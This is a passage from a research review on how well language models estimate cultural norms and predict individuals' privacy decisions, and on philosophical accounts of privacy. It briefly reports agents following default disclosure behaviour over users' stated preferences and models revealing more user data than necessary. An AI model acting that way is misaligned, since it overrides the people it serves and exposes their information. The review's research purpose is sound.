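None of this tests privacy ratings. All 23 models were open, so a leading closed model might do better. The test also lacks the groups most likely to disappear from an average. Occhipinti and colleagues had to leave out non-binary and Hispanic raters, people who hadn't finished high school, and anyone over 70, because too few had taken part.

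They recommend recruiting people from the groups of interest instead of simulating them. For privacy, this would be fairly cheap. About 30 ratings per text would estimate a group's average to within roughly 0.2 points. If each person rated 20 texts, the 250 privacy texts would require about 375 people from the group and cost about £1,100 at the rates Meisenbacher and colleagues paid.

### How well models know cultural differences

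Naming a country instead of a race or gender has a similar weakness, even in recent models. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour were in each of 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each of the 150 combinations.

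The models underestimated the differences between societies. The spread of their estimates across societies was 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. They were also poor at predicting which societies found a behaviour more acceptable. For a typical combination of behaviour and situation, the correlation between their estimates and the survey averages was only 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary conduct such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which would have given the models more to learn from.

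With a correlation this low, many societies are in the wrong order, so stretching a model's estimates to the right spread wouldn't correct them. Asking in the local language restored between 22% and 69% of the missing variation, depending on the model, but the extra variation matched the real differences more closely in only two of the four models. Saudi Arabia and Algeria used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

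The researchers also asked the models to rate the behaviours without naming a society. Three of the four models gave answers closest to the ones they had given for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But the answers weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, whose ratings ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90 for closeness. A model's default answers can therefore resemble the ones it gives for the United States without representing Americans particularly well.

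The survey is an imperfect standard because about 70% of the participants were students and the samples did not represent whole populations. Restricting the comparison to students made almost no difference for GPT-5, so the large share of students probably doesn't explain the weak match. The behaviours the study names also aren't about sharing information. Models might know more about differences in privacy norms, since people often discuss them in writing, but nobody seems to have run the same test on privacy.

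Even a model that knew every country's average would miss much of the disagreement within each country. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested how people and models choose between a cultural norm and a personal preference. One example is whether someone who values honesty should correct a colleague publicly where people expect indirect criticism. Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. In the human study, which covered five countries, people agreed least when they judged situations in their own culture. The models could match the majority's choice, but their predictions of how people's answers split had a correlation of at most 0.24 with the actual splits.

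## Predicting one person's privacy decisions

People in the same demographic group disagree so much about privacy that a judge can match the group's average and still be wrong about most of its members. An assistant that decides whether to share one user's data needs to know that user's view. Researchers have tried giving models a person's demographic profile, their stated attitudes and experience with technology, or a record of their past decisions or writing. Profiles and attitudes improve predictions only a little, while past decisions improve them much more, at least when the new decision resembles the old ones.

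### Profiles, attitudes and experience

Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PRIVACYSIM*, ran the broadest test of profiles and attitudes. They took the answers of 1,000 real people from five published surveys, 200 people from each. The surveys covered:

- who may see mental-health information that someone gives a medical chatbot (China)
- which data a future AI assistant may use for tasks such as paying the rent (United States)
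- which uses of a person's ChatGPT history are appropriate (United States)
- how people feel about chatbots that take part in group chats (several countries)
- how often people share ten kinds of personal data with chatbots (several countries, mostly in Europe)

Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received a description of each person and answered seven or ten of the survey's questions as if they were that person. The description included none of the person's answers to the data-sharing questions.

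A prediction counted as correct if it differed from the real answer by at most 15% of the scale's range, which is 15 points on the ChatGPT survey's 0-to-100 scale. The other surveys had four or five possible answers, so only an exact match counted.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, scoring 40.4% when given the person's attitudes and experience, up from 36.3% with no information about the person. The average gain across eight of the models was 3.3 points. Only three surveys recorded demographics. In those, the full description raised the average by 4.7 points, to 40.7%, and demographics alone helped least.

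The gain from the description almost disappears if near misses count as correct. When Flemings and Annavaram also accepted answers one step away on the five-point scales, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.3% without a description and 62.7% with one. When they accepted errors of up to half the scale, it scored 85.9% without a description and 83.9% with one. With the description, the model gave more exact matches but slightly more large errors.

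Always guessing the most common answer to each question would have been right 48.8% of the time, more than eight percentage points better than the best model. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the guess relies on real survey answers, including those of the person whose answer is being predicted. Including that person's answers matters little if hundreds of people answered a question, but it could matter if only a few did. Still, other people's answers to a question seem to be a better guide to one person's answer than a description of that person.

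### Whom the default answer fits

Without information about a person, the models usually answered for an average person. A summary of GPT-5.4's reasoning about the medical chatbot included a plan to "simulate a generic person with moderate privacy attitudes". Flemings and Annavaram grouped the 1,000 people by how concerned they were about privacy and how much they used AI, and calculated the average accuracy of four closed models for each group.

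| Privacy concern | Experience with AI | People | Accuracy with no description | Accuracy with attitudes and experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 161 | 33.9% | 37.3% |
| High | Medium | 226 | 33.9% | 42.4% |
| Medium | Medium | 187 | 39.9% | 41.5% |
| Low | High | 221 | 35.4% | 36.5% |
| Low | Low | 205 | 36.0% | 39.3% |

The default answer is most accurate for people with middling privacy concern and least accurate for the most concerned. It is only about two points more accurate for the least concerned than for the most concerned, so it fits people at both extremes poorly. Adding a description improved predictions most for concerned people with medium experience. Experienced users remained the hardest to predict. Flemings and Annavaram suggest, but don't test, that models may treat heavy use of AI as a sign that someone is willing to share data.

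Telling a model a person's privacy preferences may also not be enough to make it follow them. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that models have default disclosure behavior that can conflict with a user's stated preferences, and that agents sometimes follow the default instead.

Larger models and longer reasoning barely improved the predictions. When given people's attitudes and experience, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 38.0% and the full GPT-5.4 scored 39.3%, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within 0.2 points of each other. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium added half a point, which could be chance. Flemings and Annavaram also told two models to reason using established theories of privacy decisions, such as weighing benefits against risks, and found no clear gain. The most likely explanation is that the descriptions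 lack the facts that determine people's answers. If so, newer models would have the same problem.

### Preferences in a person's own words

People can also describe their privacy preferences in writing. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 smartphone users in the United States and the United Kingdom four questions, including how comfortable they were sharing information and whom they trusted. Participants typically spent about eight minutes on their answers, which formed a "privacy statement". They then decided whether specific apps could use resources such as their camera, contacts and location. Two models, GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3, made the same 14,682 decisions with and without the statements.

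Without a statement, GPT-4o matched individual decisions 66.5% of the time and Mistral 67.4%. The statements raised agreement to 70.4% and 69.9%, respectively. Averaged per person, the gains were 4.0 and 2.6 points, but individual changes ranged from a 55-point gain to a 33-point loss.

The researchers read the statements of the ten people who gained most and the ten who lost most. Those who gained had given clear rules and followed them, such as granting every permission an app asks for. Some of those who lost had written permissive statements and then refused most requests, or the reverse. Others had written balanced statements and made mixed decisions, which gave the model little useful information. A system could ask each person for a few decisions first and ignore the statement if it made the predictions worse.

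### Correction or persuasion

While the participants made their decisions, GPT-4o made its own using their statements. Groschupp and colleagues then showed each person up to eight of the model's decisions with its reasons. In 611 cases, the person and the model had disagreed about whether to allow access. People accepted the model's answer in 48.6% of these cases, rejected it in 42.1% and were unsure in the rest. They accepted its answer about 60% of the time when it was stricter than theirs, but only 27% of the time when it was more permissive.

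Some of these changes of mind look like corrections. In six of the situations, the app's request had no apparent benefit or no connection with what the app was doing, and participants still allowed 45% of these requests. Of the people who accepted a stricter decision, 60% said they did so because the model had considered technical details or how the app works. They may have overlooked those facts the first time.

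But people saw the model's argument before they answered, and saw none for the opposite decision. A fluent explanation might have moved many of them either way. The preference for stricter answers doesn't rule this out, since cautious advice may be easier to accept. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate correctness from persuasiveness. Researchers could separate the two by writing equally good reasons for allowing and denying each request, showing each person one set at random, and asking again a week later.

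The researchers' headline estimate is that the personalised model succeeds in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of request, but the lower figures count accepted answers as successes. Counting them raises the score for requests with no described situation from 71% to 87%. Only the 71% measures how well the model predicts people, because its prediction was wrong in all 611 cases.

### Attitudes compared with past decisions

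Many people say they worry about privacy and then share their data anyway, which researchers call the privacy paradox. Flemings and Annavaram use it to explain why models tended to predict people's answers slightly less well from attitudes alone than from experience alone. Their evidence is thin. Gemini 3 Flash scored 38.6% with attitudes and 39.3% with experience, while Gemma 4 31B scored 0.2 points higher with attitudes. Most of the predicted answers were also opinions about what is acceptable or what someone would allow. Only the survey on sharing data with chatbots asked how often people had actually done so, and those answers were self-reported. In the group-chat survey, the "attitudes" were beliefs about which data a chatbot can see.

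Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, provide better evidence that general attitudes are a poor guide to specific decisions. Their system, Narriva, turns a person's past survey answers into a short written portrait in four steps:

1. A model reads the past answers and writes several candidate portraits.
2. A second model tries to reproduce the person's past answers from each portrait, and the system keeps the most accurate one.
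3. A third model lists the portrait's mistakes and suggests changes, and the cycle can repeat.
4. The finished portrait goes into the prompt when a model predicts the person's answers to new questions.

The researchers tried this on five surveys. In one, 1,737 people in the UK said whether a smart-home assistant could share particular data with particular recipients. Portraits based on people's other sharing decisions predicted up to 87% of their answers, while portraits based on general attitudes predicted 67%. In a survey about biometric data, such as fingerprints, the figures were 63% and 50%.

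Always predicting "unacceptable" would do almost as well as the 67%, since 65% of the answers were "unacceptable" in a sample of 500 people from the same smart-home survey. The 87% is a real improvement, but it isn't comparable with the 40.4% in PRIVACYSIM. For the 87%, the researchers removed neutral answers and left only two options, and each person had answered well over a hundred questions in the same format.

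In the main experiment, which mixed attitudes and decisions, a model given a portrait of the person was 6 to 17 points more accurate than one with no information about them. The portraits worked about as well as the person's full set of past answers in the prompt, although for the smart-home survey they were a twentieth as long.

Accuracy varied a lot from person to person. More than 40% of the smart-home respondents had over 90% of their answers predicted correctly. Predictable people tended to follow simple rules, such as never sharing biometric data. One less predictable respondent shared health data with neighbours but never with siblings. That person might have a good reason that the survey didn't cover, such as a family quarrel.

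Attitudes may stay useful for longer than records of past behaviour. Fawaz and colleagues used portraits from a 2014 survey to reproduce the overall spread of answers about behaviour in a 2023 survey of the US public. Portraits based on 2014 attitudes did at least as well as those based on 2023 attitudes, while portraits based on 2014 behaviour did clearly worse than those based on 2023 behaviour. A person's record of decisions therefore needs regular updating as technology changes.

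### Reasoning from one decision to the next

With a written portrait, the model must still work out how the user's past decisions apply to a new request. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* describes ARIEL, a system that uses explicit rules for this step. Suppose a user has let an agent give a bank their full Social Security number to open an account. If the bank asks for only part of the number for the same purpose, ARIEL approves, because the user has already agreed to something more sensitive. If a user has refused a request, ARIEL also refuses a more intrusive version of it.

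To apply these rules, a language model first ranks types of data by how sensitive the user seems to find them, recipients by how much the user trusts them, and so on. It fills gaps in the user's history with general norms. ARIEL then compares the new request only with past requests that differ from it in at most one respect. If several apply, ARIEL follows the majority. If none applies or there is a tie, it asks the user.

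The researchers tested ARIEL on the smart-home survey and on a survey about sharing student data, such as a professor sending grades to a student's parents. They gave the system 60 past decisions per person and held back ten more for testing. The table shows how well GPT-5 identified the requests each person would approve. The F1 score combines the share of GPT-5's predicted approvals that were right with the share of the person's actual approvals that it found. A perfect score is 100.

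| What GPT-5 used | Smart home: F1 | Smart home: requests decided | Student data: F1 | Student data: requests decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge of norms | 27.1 | 100% | 62.9 | 100% |
| A list of norms from the survey | 58.4 | 100% | 51.2 | 100% |
| 60 past decisions | 79.0 | 100% | 74.0 | 100% |
| 60 past decisions, free to decline | 80.0 | 98% | 74.4 | 98% |
| ARIEL, with the same 60 decisions | 87.4 | 76% | 84.8 | 53% |

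Using a person's past decisions instead of norms greatly improves predictions on both surveys. ARIEL's further improvement is smaller than it appears. The researchers report that ARIEL cuts the F1 error on student data by 40.6%, from 25.6 to 15.2 points, but it answered only about half of those requests. On the requests ARIEL answered, GPT-5 with the past decisions in its prompt had an F1 score of 82.0, only 2.8 points lower. Most of ARIEL's improvement came from recognising which requests to send back to the user.

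Sending requests back to users limits how often an agent acts on a bad guess, but ARIEL doesn't save users much work if they have to answer half of all requests. It also can't help users with no history or detect when someone's preferences change. Some histories are inconsistent. One person refused to share bank details with a finance app for making transactions, but approved the same sharing with no stated purpose.

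A few past decisions may not be enough to predict a person's other decisions. When Groschupp and colleagues added eight of each person's decisions to GPT-4o's prompt, agreement fell by about a point and the model denied more requests. ARIEL is designed to cope with shorter histories. When it used Gemini 2.5 Pro on the smart-home survey, its F1 score was only 3.4 points lower with 20 past decisions than with 60, but it could decide far fewer requests.

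### Comments and explanations

People also reveal their views on privacy in what they write. *PrivacyReasoner* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a person's old comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, to simulate how they might respond to a new story. The system extracts short statements from these comments about the user's privacy experiences, awareness, personality, demographics and culture. It then selects the statements relevant to the new story and writes a comment the user might post. GPT-4o labels the real and simulated comments with any of 14 concerns, such as data leakage or lack of consent, and the researchers compare the labels.

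PrivacyReasoner's F1 score was 0.473, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with no information about the user scored 0.335, and one that sorted the user into one of five privacy types scored 0.403. Retrieving and summarising the user's most relevant old comments scored 0.449, so most of the gain over the model with no information came from having the comments. Scores rose as the history grew from 25 to 500 comments, but the gains became smaller.

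The test measures which concerns a person will raise in public, and these may differ from what they would allow an app to do. It also relies on a language model to label both sets of comments, although GPT-4o's labels agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 100.

Asking people to explain their decisions may be more efficient than collecting hundreds of comments. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judgments of chatbot replies rather than privacy decisions. In the study, 32 trained raters compared pairs of replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. A model then simulated each rater after seeing up to eight of that rater's earlier judgments.

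On harmlessness, average accuracy was 45.2% without examples, 48.9% with examples of the rater's judgments and 50.5% with their spoken reasons as well. Adding data on how raters had clicked through the task lowered accuracy. Examples from a different rater helped much less, so the model was learning something about the individual. But it still did no better than always guessing the rater's most common answer. The privacy studies would be easier to interpret if they included this comparison, because a model could predict someone who refuses 90% of requests with 90% accuracy by always guessing refusal, without understanding their reasons.

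### Simulating a population

Some researchers use simulated people to estimate how a whole population would react, which doesn't require any individual prediction to be right.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, built a benchmark of this kind, SP-ABCBench, with 30 tests based on 15 studies of real people. In one of those studies, people disclosed more in a casual online quiz than in a formal survey, and the simulated population should do the same. Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same family, and more reasoning didn't help.

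These scores are hard to interpret, particularly in the 11 tests of behaviour, where the published formula ignores the size of the effect in real people. A simulation that shows no effect gets 50. One in which disclosure is 1.4 times as common in the casual quiz gets about 54, and one in which it is ten times as common gets 75. Exaggerating the effect therefore raises the score, and a high score on these tests shows mainly that the effect goes in the right direction.

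The simulated people's answers could also be far too uniform. One survey question was about whether people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. When the researchers gave the simulated people detailed descriptions of their attitudes to the topic, 754 of 759 chose the highest answer. With more general descriptions of their attitudes to privacy and security, 461 did, and some mentioned not owning a shredder.

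### The private data a personal judge needs

The most useful information for predicting someone's privacy decisions is itself private. For example, a history of smart-home decisions can reveal whom a person trusts and which relatives they keep things from. Tu and colleagues warn that profiling people from their comments could violate their privacy. The comments in their study were public, but people did not write them to have their views on privacy simulated.

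Fawaz and colleagues argue that a short portrait exposes less than a full history because it leaves out specific events. They also argue that users can read and correct it. But a portrait that states outright that someone hides health information from their siblings could do more harm than a long list of survey answers if the wrong person read it.

A model that has more information about someone may also reveal more. *LUNAR* (2026) tested how well models tailor replies to a user's records and found that those best at it often exposed more of the user's behaviour than necessary. Six models, including Kimi-K2.6, scored well on both personalisation and privacy, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

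Having to share personal information may be the biggest problem for people who care most about privacy. In PRIVACYSIM, a model's default answer fitted these people worst, and predictions for some of them improved the most when the model was given a description of the person. They are probably also the least willing to share that information. Keeping a user's past decisions on their own device would reduce this problem. On the smart-home survey, ARIEL reached an F1 score of 75.5 with Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on such a device. The same model scored 62.5 when it worked from past decisions in its prompt instead.

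## What gives an opinion about privacy its authority

A judge can accurately predict the average rating, a group's ratings or one person's, but which of these it ought to match depends on why anyone's opinion about privacy should count. Some of the disagreement in the ratings doesn't bear on this question, because it comes from different readings of the word "private" or different beliefs about whether anyone could trace a text to its writer.

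### What the raters thought they were rating

Meisenbacher and colleagues used software to group the 479 participants' comments on how they decided, checked the groups by hand and described six patterns. They don't report how common each pattern was. The table adds the question each kind of rater seems to have been answering.

| What the rater looked for | Question this answers | What could prove the rater wrong |
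|---|---|---|
| Names, places, companies, usernames | Does the text contain identifiers? | Reading the text again |
| Clues to where the writer lives or works | Could someone trace the writer? | Trying to trace the writer |
| Personal content, but only if the writer is identifiable | Could this content be linked to a real person? | Trying to trace the writer |
| A sensitive topic, such as mental health | Is this kind of subject private? | No agreed test |
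| Things that are "meant to be private" | Should this stay out of public view? | No agreed test |
| How embarrassed the writer would be if named | Would exposure hurt the writer? | Asking the writer |

Suppose two raters agree that nobody could trace an anonymous post about depression, and that being traced would be painful for the writer. One could still rate the post 1 because the risk is low, and the other could rate it 5 because the topic is sensitive. Neither rater is wrong, but their average of 3 doesn't measure either the risk or the sensitivity of the topic.

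The scale makes this confusion more likely because it mixes identifiability with intimacy. Its top level also includes a recommendation that the text not be made public, and a rater might reject that recommendation while accepting the rest.

The 13 models' explanations were much more uniform than people's, and nearly all covered both sensitivity and identifiability. Meisenbacher and colleagues describe the models as "more objective and consistent" than people, but the instructions explain at least part of the consistency. The models' prompt asked how sensitive or private the text was, and gave personal and indirectly identifiable information as examples. The survey page showed people the same five levels but asked only how private the text was, and the introduction told them there were no wrong answers. People also gave one explanation for all 20 texts, while the models explained each rating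 separately.

Meisenbacher and colleagues place the privacy of a text "at the intersection of sensitivity and identifiability", but this doesn't settle how to combine the two criteria. If a text had to be both sensitive and identifiable to count as private, anonymous posts about mental illness should get low ratings. Yet the larger models rated the posts on the mental-health forum even higher than people did. Some of those posts may contain identifying details, but an intimate topic seems to be nearly enough by itself for the models to give a high rating. Giving the topic that much weight is a choice about what matters, and a rater who insists on identifiability is no less objective.

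### Facts that a majority can get wrong

Whether a text identifies its writer is a question of fact. If 55 people see no name in a post and conclude that nobody could trace it, all 55 may be wrong. The classifier that Meisenbacher and colleagues used to select texts could draw on habits of style that few readers would notice. Its task was much easier than tracing a stranger, since the blog collection had only ten authors, and for the Trustpilot reviews it guessed only the writer's gender. Still, a reader's failure to recognise an author is poor evidence that nobody else could, and a serious attempt to trace the author is better evidence than any number of ratings.

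Naming the author of an "anonymous" post proves that the post wasn't anonymous, even if most people thought it was. No similar experiment can show how much exposure matters, though philosophers who believe in objective moral truths would say that a majority can be wrong about this too.

Researchers could separate the two kinds of disagreement by telling raters the facts and asking them to rate again. Suppose two people give the message about the sister's chemotherapy a 2. The first assumes that nobody could tell who wrote it, and the second thinks that illness in the family is nothing to hide. After learning that several colleagues recognised the writer at once, the first might change the rating to 5 while the second keeps it at 2. They originally gave the same rating even though their values differed. When values differ, it does matter whose opinion counts, and that depends on what privacy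 is.

### Privacy as control over information

One influential answer is that privacy belongs to the person the information is about. Westin (2003), in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy*, restates his 1967 definition of privacy as a person's claim to determine what others should know about them, when others get that information and how they use it. According to *The right to privacy unveiled*, perhaps most philosophers who consider privacy a distinct right understand it as a right of control. Philosophers who don't consider it distinct think it is only a mixture of property rights and rights over one's own body and person.

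The best argument for letting people control information about themselves is that they bear the consequences of sharing it and often know about dangers that strangers can't see. A right that covered only what most people consider private would also give little protection to anyone with unusual needs. On this view, an average of strangers' ratings is at best an estimate of what the person would choose. A judge trained on the person's own decisions predicts that choice better, but even if it correctly predicts that the person would agree, the person still hasn't agreed.

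Raters found the Reddit confessions more private than the Enron emails. Yet the Reddit users chose to post their confessions, while the Enron employees had no say when their emails became public during a federal investigation. The ratings therefore don't measure control. If privacy is control, the Enron employees have the stronger complaint, even if their emails are dull. The Reddit users may have a complaint too, since posting a confession isn't consent to its use in research. Meisenbacher and colleagues did not consult the people who wrote the texts.

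Uninformed consent is a hard case for this account. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, criticises rules that let a company do anything with people's data as long as it notifies them and lets them refuse. People formally have control under such rules, but few would say they have much privacy. Even careful decisions can be unstable. In the smartphone study by Groschupp and colleagues, people accepted a model's opposite answer in nearly half of the disputed cases after reading its reasons.

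A defender of control can reply that people who choose badly need better information, and that their bad choices don't entitle anyone else to choose for them. *Re-reading Westin* similarly argues that the law should secure meaningful choices about privacy, which depend on public norms and on the systems people use. For example, nobody can choose to send a private message if every available service scans messages. This is a reasonable revision of the control view, but it makes one person's control depend on rules that the person can't set alone.

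### Privacy as the norms of a setting

Nissenbaum's own theory, contextual integrity, starts from those shared rules. She introduced it to legal scholars in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), and the later article states it in terms of information flows. A flow respects privacy if it follows the legitimate norms of its social setting, such as medicine, education or friendship. To check this, one has to specify five things:

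- **Sender:** the person who wrote the chemotherapy message.
- **Subject:** the sister, and also the writer, who is hiding the reason for a week off.
- **Recipient:** a close friend, for instance, or everyone in the office.
- **Type of information:** an illness and the date of treatment.
- **Transmission principle:** the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence".

A friend who receives the message in confidence and pins it to an office noticeboard breaks a norm. The privacy ratings leave out these circumstances, so on this theory the question "How private is this text?" is incomplete.

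Nissenbaum cites survey evidence that people interpret a description differently if some of the five details are missing. This could explain part of the low agreement about isolated texts, but the evidence from fuller scenarios is mixed. For *PrivacyLens*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote short cases with all five details and asked three people whether each clearly described case was privacy-sensitive. Agreement was high, at 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, another score that corrects for chance. But when Wu and colleagues used scenarios from the same collection and asked people to rate an assistant's responses, alpha was only 0.36. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second covers helpfulness as well as privacy. Still, they may mean that people agree more easily on whether a situation is sensitive than on whether someone has handled it well.

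Medicine provides the best argument for giving norms authority over individual wishes. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid treatment, which endangers others as well as themselves. There would therefore be good reason for medical confidentiality even if most patients said they didn't care about it. Protecting others can also count against a patient's wish for privacy, since doctors may need to report a contagious disease to health officials.

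Nissenbaum favours established norms by default, because they usually represent a compromise between many interests. A new practice can still overturn them if it better serves the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting.

One of Nissenbaum's examples of an established norm is that people don't ask their coworkers about their salaries. This is a hard case for her theory because the norm spares people embarrassment but can also help an employer hide unequal pay. A survey might show that most employees find the question intrusive without showing that the norm deserves protection. Nissenbaum acknowledges that some critics regard the supposed compromise as a fiction that favours powerful people, and hopes careful evaluation will reveal where they are right.

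Someone still has to carry out that evaluation. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, objects that a context can't decide anything, and that the theory doesn't rank freedom, security, efficiency and other values that a person would have to weigh. People can also dispute what the setting is. Supporters of the theory compare someone using a search engine to a researcher in a library, while Google would probably describe the same person as a customer. Diamantis worries about courts, where companies can afford to argue for the description that suits them. Anyone who writes scenarios for a privacy judge faces a similar difficulty, because the description can determine which norms apply. Contextual integrity is a good guide to the facts and reasons that matter, but it often leaves the final judgment to a person without explaining that person's authority.

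### Privacy as what suitable observers would judge

A third account ties privacy to human reactions. Philosophers call a concept response-dependent if what falls under it depends on how suitable observers would respond in suitable conditions. Colour is the usual example. A tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal vision in daylight. On this account, a text is private if suitable readers would judge it private.

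This account best explains why ratings are worth collecting. It fits the view of Tamber and colleagues that human judgment is part of what makes a disclosure a violation. It also allows raters to be wrong, because a tired or careless rater isn't a suitable observer. Averaging removes some of these errors.

For an American court to find that a government search violated someone's privacy, the person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable (Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood, 2025, *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence*). In a case about location tracking, Justice Samuel Alito understood reasonable expectations as those of "the average person", according to a passage cited in *What Is It About Location?* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2020). If Alito is right, the average opinion is close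 to what a court needs to judge whether an expectation is reasonable.

Choosing the observers is difficult because no test identifies a good observer of privacy without assuming some view of what privacy is. An optician, by contrast, can test for normal colour vision by checking whether someone can tell certain colours apart. If any attentive adult qualifies as an observer of privacy, most of the 677 raters do. If observers must understand how people get traced from small details, few of the raters may qualify. If they must know what exposure is like for someone in the author's position, other members of a mental-health forum might be better judges of its posts than the general public.

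Suppose a larger study confirmed what the ratings from the eight non-binary raters suggest, that non-binary people rate texts as more private than others do. The majority might be overlooking a danger that non-binary people know from experience, or the smaller group might be more cautious than the texts warrant. Counting raters can't show which explanation is right, and until we know, we can't use the account to judge how private the texts are.

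People's reactions also change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on privacy describes how intimate themes that were once private have moved into public life. If people stopped minding tracking because they had lived with it for years, a standard based on their current reactions would imply that tracking no longer violated their privacy. Using an earlier generation's reactions would avoid this result, but someone would have to justify choosing that generation.

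### Are crowdsourced preferences privacy norms?

Researchers who use contextual integrity often ask members of the public which disclosures are acceptable and then treat the answers as norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is a mistake. They reviewed nine works that apply the theory to language models and concluded that all nine rely on substitutes for privacy norms, such as laws or people's preferences. Their case against crowdsourcing can be set out in five steps:

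1. A flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of its setting.
2. These norms serve a collective good, so they can conflict with what particular people want.
3. An existing norm can also be unjust, because it may reflect the victory of some people's interests over others'.
4. Surveys about acceptable disclosures record people's preferences.
5. Survey answers therefore don't establish what the norms are or whether they are legitimate, and researchers shouldn't treat them as the correct answers.

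For the second step, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu use the example of American doctors, who must report certain diseases to protect public health even though patients may object to the loss of confidentiality. This shows that a justified rule can conflict with someone's wishes. Survey respondents might still support the rule, because people may dislike having their own illness reported but want doctors to report everyone's. Gerdon's survey results on health data are consistent with this.

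The third step is convincing, and Shao and colleagues' collection shows how a vote can miss a minority's concerns. They drew cases from American regulations, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from crowd workers, and kept only the 493 that at least two of three annotators called privacy-sensitive. This vote could exclude a danger that mainly members of a vulnerable group recognise, even if the researchers had found it in the literature on such groups. Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, whom Diamantis cites, make a similar complaint about norms in general.

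The fourth step is the weakest because it depends on how the survey question is worded. "Would you mind?" measures a preference, while "Would people in this setting expect this?" is about a norm. Norms are partly shared expectations, and Nissenbaum notes that people commonly react to a breach with surprise, shame or anger, so asking people what they expect is a sensible way to find out what the norms are. One of the nine works asked its eight annotators for expectations across the population instead of their own preferences. Eight people are too few to represent a population, but a larger sample would help.

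Nissenbaum has used surveys in this way herself. In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) asked 569 people how well various scenarios met their privacy expectations, and systematically varied who received the information and how the recipient used it. Both changes strongly affected the ratings. On average, even people whom a standard questionnaire classified as unconcerned about privacy rated the scenarios as falling short of their expectations. People with different levels of concern largely agreed about what counts as a violation.

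Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reply that this study asked for individual preferences so that it could be compared with older surveys. But if people with very different general attitudes object to the same uses of information, a shared norm explains this better than a coincidence of tastes. Shvartzshnaider had earlier viewed crowdsourcing more favourably. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2016) proposed translating users' "privacy expectations (norms)" into rules for software.

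A well-designed survey can provide good evidence of what privacy norms are, but it can't show that they are legitimate. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept surveys as a starting point. Martin and Nissenbaum write that the findings of their location study, whose main survey had 1,500 respondents, don't by themselves support specific regulations, but they think such findings give judges and regulators something better than intuition.

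Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest settling what the norms are through discussion among experts, such as academics, government representatives and people from industry. Unlike a poll, a panel can examine reasons. But their examples leave out the patients and forum users whose information is at risk, and expertise in medicine or software doesn't make someone an authority on how much exposure another person should accept.

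Their argument also doesn't undermine every use of ratings. Meisenbacher and colleagues asked how private a text seems, and they warn that their results apply only to their own definition of privacy. The argument is a serious objection when someone treats a low rating as permission to share the text.

### An author who minds and a husband who never posted

Suppose someone writes on a hobby forum, "I've started swimming at the Eastside pool on Tuesday evenings." Most readers would rate this harmless, but the author has left a violent partner and regrets revealing where that partner could find them.

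If privacy is control, the author's wish to remove the post is enough to make it private. The other two accounts can reach the same answer once we know about the former partner. Contextual integrity considers who receives the information and the harm that may follow, and observers who knew the history would hardly call the post harmless. Readers gave it a 1 because they didn't know that history. A judge that matched their ratings perfectly would lack the same information, and reading the text more accurately would not provide it.

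Now suppose there is no danger, and the author just dislikes strangers knowing about the swimming. Better information would no longer change the readers' minds. The author should still be able to delete the post or tell an assistant not to mention it, because respecting that wish takes almost nothing from other people. A clubmate who casually mentions the swimming has much less clearly violated the author's privacy, since no common norm forbids it. The author can therefore decide what happens to the post, but the author's opinion alone may not determine whether the clubmate did anything wrong.

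Deciding whose opinion has authority is harder when a text is about someone other than its writer. Meisenbacher and colleagues illustrate their survey with a post by a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feels she is a burden on her husband. She describes him sitting silently with his head down, and asks how others help the people who care for them. She chose to reveal her own distress, but her post also reveals her husband's.

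Under Westin's definition, both of them have a claim, because the post contains information about both. If she wants to publish it and he objects, control alone can't decide between them. Averaging strangers' opinions doesn't solve the problem either, because raters score the text as a whole and aren't asked to consider each person it affects. The rater who went by how embarrassed the writer would be was thinking only of her. A text could get a low average because its author has nothing to fear, even if it exposes somebody else.

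Contextual integrity handles this case best, because it treats the sender and the subject as separate people. Support forums exist to help people, who often can't describe an illness without describing their family. A norm that gave every relative a veto would defeat that purpose. A norm against naming relatives, or giving details that would let neighbours recognise them, would protect the husband while barely restricting his wife. Whether this post contains such details is a question of fact that doesn't depend on her willingness to publish it or on the raters' average.

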